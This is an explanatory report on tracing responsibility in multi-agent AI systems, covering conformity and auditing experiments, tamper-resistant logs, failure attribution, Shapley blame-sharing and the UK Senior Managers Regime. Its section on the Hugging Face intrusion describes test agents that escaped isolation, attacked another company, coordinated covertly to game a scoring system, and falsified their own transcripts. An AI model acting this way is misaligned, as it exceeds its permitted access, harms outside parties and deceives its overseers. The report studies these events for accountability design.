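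Bose used scripted agents as the actors. When the prompt described an ordinary group task, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt announced a replication of the Asch experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the right answer and then overriding it. It conformed 39.2% of the time when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

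A model that conforms in a test may therefore be reproducing a story from its training data. This doesn't refute Shehata and Li's result, because they report nothing in their prompts that names an experiment, and the collapse still occurred. They also presented the other agents as auditors who would correct the model's errors, which gave it more reason to defer than a group of strangers would. But Bose found near-zero conformity rates without the label, so conformity shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of language models. Bose plans a bystander experiment for the next stage, so the same control doesn't yet exist for diffusion of responsibility.

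### A direct test of shared responsibility

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) came closer to testing diffusion in isolation. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan planted a fault, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, in one of the first five steps, and also ran matching cases without a fault. Some agents received a paragraph making each of them personally responsible for reporting anomalies, while others received one making that responsibility shared.

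Before the test, Arslan published a prediction that shared responsibility would do more harm as the number of companies in the chain rose from one to three to six. The test sent 345,600 requests to each of two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the prediction failed for both.

Arslan also found a smaller effect that he hadn't set out to test. To measure how well a chain told faulty cases from clean ones, he subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct alarms. Telling agents they were personally responsible raised this score by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT, though, only the most emphatic of three versions of the paragraph made a clear difference. It said three times that the duty was the agent's alone. So wording can produce something like diffusion in these models, but the effect is small and one of the two models barely shows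 it.

### Auditors that repeat what they are told

The more serious failure in Arslan's experiment came afterwards, when a separate auditor had to identify the step where each fault had entered. Each agent that raised an alarm filed a report giving the type of anomaly, a step listed as the "Suspected origin", and a description in its own words. In 95% of cases, the auditor, a Qwen model, named a step that one of the agents had already suggested.

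In about 60% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases, no agent had suggested the right step. The auditor found it in only 4.1% of these cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five possible steps. When the same auditor read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the right step in 60.3% of these cases. Arslan then deleted the "Suspected origin" line from the reports and changed nothing else.

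| Model running the chain | Agents' suggestion | Auditor right with the line | Auditor right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Because the line helped when it was right but did harm when it was wrong, the effect of deleting it depends on how often the agents' suggestions are wrong. Based on the gains and losses in the table, deleting it improves the auditor's overall accuracy once that rate exceeds about a quarter. Claude Haiku 4.5's suggestions were wrong in 27% of cases, close to that threshold, and deleting the line barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy.

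Stronger auditors had the same weakness. In a smaller test on the GPT-4.1 Mini chain's wrong suggestions, deleting the line raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. The gains were larger in a second simulation, of a software supply chain, where Arslan found no clear loss when the suggestions were right. Both environments were artificial, but the gain appeared with every auditor he tried.

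The auditor also passed on false alarms. When nothing was wrong but an agent had reported a fault, it blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 cases. When nothing was wrong and no agent had reported a fault, it made no accusation in 7,996 cases. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor almost never makes an accusation of its own, but there was no fault to find in those cases, so they can't show whether it would catch one that every agent had missed.

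In the refund case, a worker's report might read "ordered 33 days ago, outside the 30-day limit, refused". This gives the checker the worker's interpretation along with the facts, and the easiest response is to confirm that 33 is more than 30. If the checker received the policy and both dates without a verdict, it would at least have to decide which date counts.

### Checkers that share a blind spot

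Even a checker that hasn't seen the worker's verdict may repeat the worker's mistake if both run on the same model, because copies with the same weights tend to read an unclear rule the same way. Their agreement then looks to the retailer like two independent opinions.

Suppose an AI model checking for errors misses 20 of every 100. If a second checker's misses were unrelated to the first's, the two together would miss 4, and three such checkers would miss fewer than 1. Now suppose the model never catches 15 of those 20 errors and misses the other 5 by chance. Two copies of the model would together miss a little over 15, and adding more copies could never bring the number below 15.

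Using a different company's model as a checker has limited benefit, because different models often make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which are the ones a company would most want as checkers.

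A varied group may still be less prone to conformity, although the evidence is mixed. In Shehata and Li's tests with the research questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 64% of the time when all five auditors were Gemini and 87% when they were a mixture of three models. GPT-5.4, however, was right 62% of the time with five auditors from its own family and 43% with five Claudes.

### Giving each check to one agent

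The simplest remedy is to make each check one agent's job. The volunteer's dilemma has stable outcomes in which one party always acts and the rest never do, as well as the one in which everybody hesitates. The game doesn't determine which party acts, so somebody has to choose. The retailer could assign one agent to check the dates, another the amounts and a third the condition of the goods, instead of asking all three to look for errors.

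Arslan's effect is small and depends on wording, so it gives only modest support for telling an agent that a check is its own responsibility. The case for assigning responsibility is stronger among the companies, where a check costs money and people can assume somebody else has paid for it.

The drawback of assigning a check to one agent is that no other agent catches what it misses. Mohsen and Naumov's design instead has at least two agents who could stop each harm. The retailer can combine the two approaches by giving the same check to two agents and telling neither about the other. Each then works as though it were alone, and an ordinary program compares their answers.

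### Hiding earlier verdicts

Better evidence supports withholding other agents' conclusions. Arslan's auditors improved when he removed one line, and Shehata and Li's models mostly did well until they were told about a consensus. But withholding conclusions also loses good suggestions, so a company should first measure how often its agents' conclusions are right, using cases where it knows the answer.

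Arslan proposes keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a developer can hide the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to everyone else. The auditor could also record its own verdict before seeing the worker's, with any disagreement going to a person. It should also have the original documents. When the GPT-4.1 Mini chain's suggestions were wrong, deleting the line raised accuracy to 45%, while reading the documents raised it to 60%.

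A company whose models share blind spots and whose auditors repeat what they read needs to both vary the models and hide verdicts from the auditors. Hiding verdicts doesn't fix the shared blind spots. Arslan's auditors were always different models from the agents they audited, and they still repeated what they read.

### Varying the checkers

Because language models tend to make the same mistakes, Gradient Institute recommends adding other kinds of checks, such as fixed rules and human review. Once the retailer has settled on the delivery date, a short program can count the days, so the check doesn't depend on a language model interpreting the rule correctly.

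A company can also test whether a second checker adds anything. The retailer could plant 100 wrong decisions among the claims and record which ones each checker misses. If each misses 20 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 4 of the same errors. If both miss 15 of the same errors, the second checker is catching only 5 that the first one missed, and the retailer would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check.

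## Tracing an outcome to the agents and companies behind it

Some errors will get past every checker. When the customer who ordered 33 days ago complains about being refused, the retailer has to find out which worker refused her, what information that worker had, and who gave it the task. It can do this only if somebody recorded these facts while the agents were running.

### What a record has to contain

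*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor must establish about an agent's action: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Ordinary logs often lack the information needed to do this. In one of the paper's examples, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the second one. Without those two facts, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them.

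When one agent delegates to another, the handover needs an entry of its own. For the first refund worker, it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who delegated to whom | orchestrator run 12, to worker 1 |
| Task | decide claims 1 to 300 |
| Authority | approve or refuse refunds, but not edit the policy; granted by the manager's request on Monday |
| Inputs | the refund policy, and the order and delivery dates of each claim |
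| Versions | the policy, the model and the worker's standing instructions |

The versions matter because the vendor may replace the model between the refusal and the complaint, and after that nobody can repeat the decision under the same conditions.

Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the retailer's record omits delivery dates, nobody can tell from it whether a refusal broke a rule whose time limit starts at delivery. Nian and colleagues classify such cases as "undecidable", a third verdict alongside compliance and violation.

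The evidence also has to resist tampering, because the company holding it may have a motive to change it in a dispute. Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they do this. The weakest are records that anyone with access can edit unnoticed. The next level only accepts additions. In the level above that, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The strongest records have digital signatures that outsiders can verify, though a signature can't show whether a record was changed before it was signed.

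### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record traces actions to principals. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the record identifies every party from the agent that acted back to the principal. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of parties the record identifies, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first missing party.

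Suppose that four actions led to the customer's refusal, and that the orchestrator and the mail system ran under accounts that several people and agents shared.

| Action | Full chain | Parties identified |
|---|---|---|
| Manager starts the job | manager, retailer | 2 of 2 |
| Orchestrator assigns the claim | orchestrator, manager, retailer | 1 of 3 (orchestrator) |
| Worker refuses the claim | worker, orchestrator, manager, retailer | 2 of 4 (worker, orchestrator) |
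| Worker sends the letter | worker, orchestrator, manager, retailer | 0 of 4 |

Only one of the four chains is complete, so attribution completeness is 25%. The depth is (2 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4, or 1.25, compared with 3.25 for a perfect record. If the retailer recorded who started each orchestrator run, completeness would rise to 75% and depth to 2.25. Giving each agent its own identifier for sending mail would complete the last chain.

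The letter scores zero even though the retailer's name is printed at the top. The customer knows where to complain without the chain, but the retailer and the vendor need it to settle which of them caused the refusal.

Both measures are averages, so a retailer with complete chains for 899 of its 900 decisions would report 99.9%, even if the one incomplete chain was for the decision in dispute. A complete chain also doesn't show that the worker counted from the order date, so the worker's assumption record is needed too.

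Keeping such records doesn't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against the rules and signs a record of it. The median delay over 1,000 actions was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But the program recorded only the agent that acted and its session, not the delegations that led to the action, and the researchers list capturing the whole chain of delegations as an open problem. They also built the tools that produced their evidence, and they haven't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

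If the logs are missing, the text itself may still show which agent wrote it. Another of their tools plants a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the key can later detect, though it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. The tool assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent across the main tests. In a harder test that removed every agent's name, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, but other methods reached 4% at most.

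### Finding the step that went wrong

Knowing who did what is not enough to identify the step that caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made identifying that step, a task called failure attribution, into a test for language models. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

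Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then looked for the error in each log by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. On a hand-built system, no method found the right step more than 9% of the time.

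Those logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures can't be attributed reliably from such logs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures. It includes every instruction, message and tool result, and what is needed to run each system again. The table shows how well an agent attributed the failures when it could search these records and knew the right answer to the original task.

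| What the investigating agent had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

The 76% gain that Chen and colleagues highlight is relative, a rise from 17% to 30%. An investigator may not have the right answer, and without it the full record led to the right step in 26% of cases.

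Scores have risen since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and has a model choose among the suspicious steps. On Who&When, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. On a text sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it found the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%.

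The higher scores on the newer benchmark are probably due largely to how it was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers of Who&When Pro created each of its 12,326 failures by inserting an error into a run that had succeeded. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but it also seems much easier to spot. When Deng and colleagues had the same model read each log in a single pass, it found the right step in 17.9% of the original failures and 69.7% of the inserted ones. Failures in hand-built systems also remain hard to trace. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports finding the right step in 55.2% of failures by automatically generated systems but only 29.3% by hand-built ones, using Claude Opus 5 for both.

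A high score may also require no understanding of the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving customers of an airline and a shop. Naming the last step of each failed run as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the agents had failed by giving up too early, and the labels placed these failures at the point where they gave up. The methods Naagarajan and Streif tested did no better than this rule on such failures, although several published methods kept a clear advantage on other data.

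They also checked how many failures had a step after which success was no longer possible. They could confirm such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. At the shop, they could confirm one in about 2% of failures. An investigator who names a single decisive step for every failure will therefore often name one that doesn't exist.

### Blaming the checker

If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake and misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to that agent rather than to the earlier error, because the system could still have recovered until then.

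Suppose a worker agent refuses a customer's refund based on the order date, and the checker that the retailer assigned to verify dates passes the refusal. Correcting either agent would have saved the refund. The worker is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but the checker is at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule. Both rules accept the same causal facts, so those facts can't settle whose failure counts. That depends on what each agent was supposed to do.

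Blaming the checker makes sense when everyone expects mistakes at the earlier stage and the check exists to catch them. If a newspaper misspells a name, an editor might reasonably question the proofreader before the reporter. Blaming the checker makes less sense when the earlier party had a full duty of its own. A bookkeeper who falsifies the accounts is still responsible even if the auditor misses it.

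The rule also gives vendors a way to shift blame. A vendor whose workers often misread policies could add a weak checker, or ask the customer's staff to approve each batch, and blame for the failures would then fall on whoever approved the work. So anyone who applies the rule should first ask whether the checker had the information and time to do its job.

### Replaying a failure and sharing it out

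Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded failure with something changed. If the failure disappears, the change points to a cause. Suppose worker A drafts letters refusing refunds, and checkers B and C review them. A letter goes out at five o'clock if at least one checker has approved it. A counts the refund window from the order date and refuses a $60 refund, and both checkers approve.

- If A counts from delivery, the customer gets her $60.
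- If B rejects the draft, C's approval is enough and the letter still goes out.
- If C rejects it, B's approval is enough.

Changing one agent at a time therefore identifies only A as responsible. B and C each have the same excuse as the three factories on the river: the outcome would have been the same if only that one had acted differently. Only a replay that changes both checkers together shows that they mattered.

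The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, accounts for such combinations. The calculation starts with all three agents behaving correctly and introduces their mistakes one at a time. For each order, it assigns the whole loss to the agent whose mistake completes the harm. An agent's share is the average loss assigned to it across all possible orders.

| Order of mistakes | Who completes the harm |
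|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share of the $60 is $40, and B and C have $10 each. With n agents, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of agents in the group, and v(S) is the loss if only the members of S make their mistakes.

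These shares measure contribution, not fault. A may have done nothing wrong despite its $40 share, since the policy's wording allowed A's reading. If the retailer had told C to check only the amounts, C would have done its job properly and still have a $10 share.

The shares also depend on whom we include. A clear instruction from the manager would have prevented the refusal too. If we count her as a fourth party, she and A have $25 each, and B and C have $5 each. A's share falls by more than a third, although its actions haven't changed. A vendor and a retailer who had agreed to split losses by Shapley value would therefore have good reason to argue about whom to count.

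### Tracing contributions without replay

Each added agent doubles the number of groups to test, from 8 with three agents to 1,024 with ten. Replays are also unreliable, because a language model may answer differently the second time, and one early change can alter everything that follows.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids replays by working backwards from the finished output. A language model traces each statement that counts towards the result to the earlier statements it came from and the agents that made them. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose work was enough to produce the result and divides the credit within those groups.

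In one example, agent B supplies a key piece of evidence and agent E writes the answer from it. Three other agents contribute background, a rewording and a summary, none of which the answer uses. B and E each get half the credit and the others get none.

In a test with three agents answering medical questions, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than a full Shapley calculation, equivalent to one call instead of seven. It ranked the agents in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The result still depends on a language model's judgement of which statement came from which, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is only one correct way to link them.

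They also found agents that contributed little to the output but did great damage when they failed. The refund checkers could easily be among them. A checker that silently approves a draft adds no statement to the letter, so a method that follows statements would probably give it no share. The method is therefore better suited to finding whose work produced a good result than who should have stopped a bad one.

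### Signed messages and graded causes

Du and Chen designed their auditing system, AUDITA, to assign blame. Every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The messages go into a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. An agent's list of earlier messages counts as an admission of what prompted the new one, so investigators don't have to guess.

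After an incident, AUDITA first sets aside messages whose effects never reached the outcome. If C had approved the draft at six o'clock, after the letters went out, C would drop out here. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages whose correction would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding certain others as they were. The grade for such a set is

1 / (messages corrected + messages held fixed)

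and each party receives the highest grade of any set it belongs to. Correcting A alone would have saved the customer's refund, so A's grade is 1. Correcting B works only together with C, so each has a grade of ½. The grades add up to 2 because they aren't shares of anything.

AUDITA confirms each cause by replay before reporting it, and it finds a party culpable only if that party also breached a registered duty. When evidence is missing, it reports a range of possible grades instead of an acquittal. On mathematics problems, its error was about a third of that of a language model acting as judge. When Du and Chen tested both systems on genuine accidents, AUDITA blamed nobody, while the language model judges always named someone.

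The guarantees depend on three assumptions: the system can be rerun exactly, all influence between agents passes through the recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. The first assumption probably wouldn't hold for the refund workers. They run on a model that the vendor reaches over the internet, and such models don't produce exactly the same output each time, so AUDITA could offer only statistical support.

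AUDITA's verdict would also depend on the list of duties. If nobody had registered a duty to ask about unclear rules, the worker would have caused the refusal without breaching a duty, and AUDITA would find no agent culpable. The responsibility gap would then come from the list, and so from whoever drew it up.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Tracing gets harder when the harm crosses from one company to another, since each may hold only part of the record. Companies often exchange information as reports, and Arslan's auditors tended to repeat the conclusions in such reports. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

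In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards but had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents misusing an internal service during a test. They let the test continue. |
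| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised the service and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face. |
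| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

It took a week after the attack ended to identify OpenAI as the company behind it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems, OpenAI had its agents' records, and the connection emerged when the two companies spoke.

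Once the attack had been traced to the agents, naming the principal was easy, because all the agents were OpenAI's. Tracing the attack further was much harder. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

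The agents also built a delegation chain that nobody had authorised. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work passed down from the coordinator. A record of official handovers would have linked every agent to OpenAI but omitted the instructions the agents were actually following.

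The 700 agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and they copied one another's methods. Correcting any one of them would probably have changed little, so it makes little sense to look for a single decisive agent.

People's decisions are easier to identify. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages. But an earlier response might not have been enough. OpenAI blocked the weakness it found on 5 July, and three days later the agents got out through a different one.

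### What the two investigations could establish

METR could reconstruct the order of events and the agents' apparent motive from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked so that they could trick it, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues.

Its report also has several limits:

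- Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, on a period that OpenAI had defined.
- OpenAI's response and the earlier incidents during training were outside the investigation, so METR couldn't confirm OpenAI's account of the warning signs.
- The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.
- A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data.
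- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of what they did, though METR saw this only on a small scale.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

OpenAI's report covers the warnings, the company's response and the roles of two models. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate the key findings, but the report is still OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

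Neither report can establish why training produced agents that behaved this way. OpenAI notes that the research model trained during a period when agents were already leaving one another messages, which may have contributed to the behaviour. To test this, someone would have to train a comparable model without that exposure and compare the two. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data.

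### Storage, privacy and unreliable reasons

Text is cheap to store. If each of the 900 refund claims took five steps of 10,000 tokens each, the full record would contain 45 million tokens, or roughly 180 megabytes. Reading the record is much more expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits on its investigation, and the Who&When experts averaged almost half an hour of work per failure.

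Privacy is a harder problem because a complete record of the refund claims would contain everything customers wrote, including any illness or divorce they gave as the reason for a late return. Data protection law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing personal details, or storing only a fingerprint of each document in the shared record, but acknowledge that they haven't established which of these would leave enough information for an audit. A fingerprint can confirm that a letter is unaltered, but if the retailer has deleted the letter, its contents can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

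The retailer could keep only the two dates, the policy version and the decision, which contain little that is private. That is enough for questions the retailer has thought of in advance, but before the complaint nobody had thought to ask which date the workers were counting from. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full record under restricted access until the deadline for complaints has passed, and only the short version after that.

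A model generates the written reasoning in a record as text, and it may not describe what determined the model's action, even though it looks like an explanation. In Bose's conformity experiment, a model sometimes stated the right answer and then gave the wrong one. Reasoning is even less reliable when an agent expects somebody to judge that reasoning. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed the scoring system would read them.

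The retailer can check a stated reason by replaying the case. Suppose the worker wrote that it refused the claim because the order was 33 days old. The retailer can change the order date to 28 days ago, leave the delivery date at 27 days ago, and run the same worker on the claim several times. If it still refuses every time, the age of the order didn't decide the case. The retailer can run this test only if it recorded which model, instructions and policy the worker used, and if the vendor still offers that model.

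## Putting a named person in charge

A replay can show why a worker refused a claim, but the customer still needs somebody to correct the decision. Before the claims go out, the retailer could name one person to answer for them. Governments and banks have tried this with human staff and had mixed results.

### Many hands and four ways to assign responsibility

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each official personally, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted of their own will.

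Failing to act can also count as a contribution. In the refund case, the contributors then include the manager who skipped a trial run, the engineer who built worker agents that guess when they should ask, and whoever wrote "within 30 days" without saying when the period starts. The agents themselves are excluded, because it makes little sense to ask whether they acted willingly.

*The Quest for Responsibility* (Bovens, 1998) compared four ways of assigning responsibility within an organisation. The table applies them to the refunds and gives a weakness of each.

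| Who answers | In the refund case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | The retailer repays the customers and bears any penalty. | Shareholders bear the cost, and the people who made the decisions may carry on as before. |
| The person at the top | The chief executive answers for every refusal. | She may have known nothing about the refunds, and her staff have little reason to tell her. |
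| Everyone jointly | The whole refund team shares the blame. | An employee who warned about the policy fares no better than one who ignored the warning. |
| Each person, by contribution | The manager answers for skipping the trial, and the engineer for the guessing. | Outsiders have to find out who did what, and each contribution may look too small to matter. |

Bovens thought individual accountability was the most promising of the four models, but only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. An employee who would lose her job for questioning the Friday deadline has little chance to do that.

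Naming a person in advance combines the second and fourth approaches. The person is senior, but she answers only for her own conduct in an area defined beforehand. Outsiders have less to find out because they already know whose job it was. This arrangement is also roughly what we would expect from Naumov and Tao's theorem, since a group that never wants to share responsibility has to give the decision to one of its members.

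### How British banks do it

The UK built its financial regulation around named people after the crisis of 2007–08. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. It is part of a wider scheme that also includes yearly checks on staff who could cause significant harm and basic conduct rules for almost everyone else (National Law Review, *SM&CR Phase 2*, 2026).

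Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that defines the part of the business they answer for. The firm also keeps a map showing how these areas fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are easier to see. Under the duty of responsibility, if the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The conduct rules separately require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control.

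A senior manager doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not act reasonably. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

That may be one reason the duty of responsibility has hardly been used. According to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a 2026 article on the reforms, regulators have brought no cases under it, and the public hasn't seen a noticeable rise in action against individuals.

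Regulators have used the conduct rules, though, in a case that resembles handing work to an AI vendor. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly. TSB had outsourced the work to a company in the same group. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise that outsourcing. He hadn't done enough to make sure the supplier was ready, and he was held responsible for that even though he hadn't written the faulty software.

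It is hard to tell whether the regime has made managers more careful. When the PRA evaluated it in 2020, most firms said it had improved behaviour, but they were giving their own regulator an opinion of its rules. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widespread wish to streamline the regime without losing its benefits. A shortage of cases could mean either that managers now prevent more breaches or that the duty is too hard to enforce.

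In October 2026, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, proposed to lighten the regime, partly by ending the yearly certification of staff below the senior managers. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) puts the number of people the regime covers at about 139,000, and the FCA expects the reforms to cut firms' yearly compliance costs of £434.5 million by around 53%. Firms would still have to keep statements of responsibilities up to date but would no longer send revised versions to the regulators. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and parts of the plan need new legislation.

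Keeping the statements inside the firm saves paperwork, but it leaves the record of who was in charge with a company that may later be party to a dispute. If agents can decide 900 claims in a morning, the record has to show who was in charge that morning and should be hard to alter afterwards.

A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026) describes another change, in which the regulators would remove some senior roles and let the remaining managers rely more on delegation and layers of management to show that they are accountable. That seems reasonable when the layers consist of people who can each explain what they did, but it would be a weaker defence for a manager whose next layer was an AI orchestrator.

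### Reasonable steps when the software decides

The regime has no separate role for AI, and both regulators have told Parliament they see no need for one, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In many firms, the obvious person to put in charge of AI is the chief operations officer, who usually looks after technology, while the chief risk officer oversees the controls. But a manager in charge of insurance claims remains responsible for them even when software makes the decisions, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that she could avoid that responsibility by blaming her colleagues in technology.

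It is less clear what the senior manager has to do. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. Addleshaw Goddard thinks past cases give part of the answer: managers should consider what a tool is for, how well its developers tested it and what it depends on, and then monitor how it performs.

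The firm also describes a case that past decisions don't settle. A senior manager approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. Processing times fall from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and does serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

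In the refund job, 5% would be 45 customers, and the manager should still look for them even if the other 855 got faster decisions. Whether she did enough should depend less on how many customers gained than on whether she knew what kinds of claim the tool got wrong, whether she could have kept those claims for a person to decide, and how quickly she would learn of a failure.

The FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy for AI in retail finance. At the first three, a human operates the tool, works with it or takes its advice. At the fourth, the AI prepares an action and a human authorises it. At the fifth, the AI acts within limits while a human monitors the results. The FCA thinks the existing rules work well at the first three levels but less well at the last two. The refund job is at the fifth level, because the workers pay or refuse customers and the manager sees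 only the totals.

### Naming someone for the refunds

The retailer isn't a bank, so the Senior Managers Regime doesn't apply to it, but it could copy the method. It could write a statement making the manager responsible for every refund decision, whether a person or an agent makes it. Her duties would include settling what the policy means, approving any change to the agents, and answering complaints. The statement would also give her the power to stop the job.

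Before the 900 claims go out, her reasonable steps might be these:

1. She reads the policy, or has a colleague read it, and looks for rules that two careful people could apply differently.
2. She runs the agents on 40 claims and decides the same claims herself without looking at their answers.
3. She settles any difference and has the vendor add the answer to the workers' instructions.
4. She tells refused customers how to reach a person, and reads the first complaints the day they arrive.

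If 60 of the 900 claims depend on the starting date, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. She would have a good chance of finding the problem, as long as at least one such claim went to a worker counting from the order date. If she did all this and was unlucky, she would still have to explain and correct the refusals, but it would be unfair to punish her. If she skipped the trial to meet the deadline, she would have much less of an excuse, and so would whoever set the deadline if they knew it left no time for a trial.

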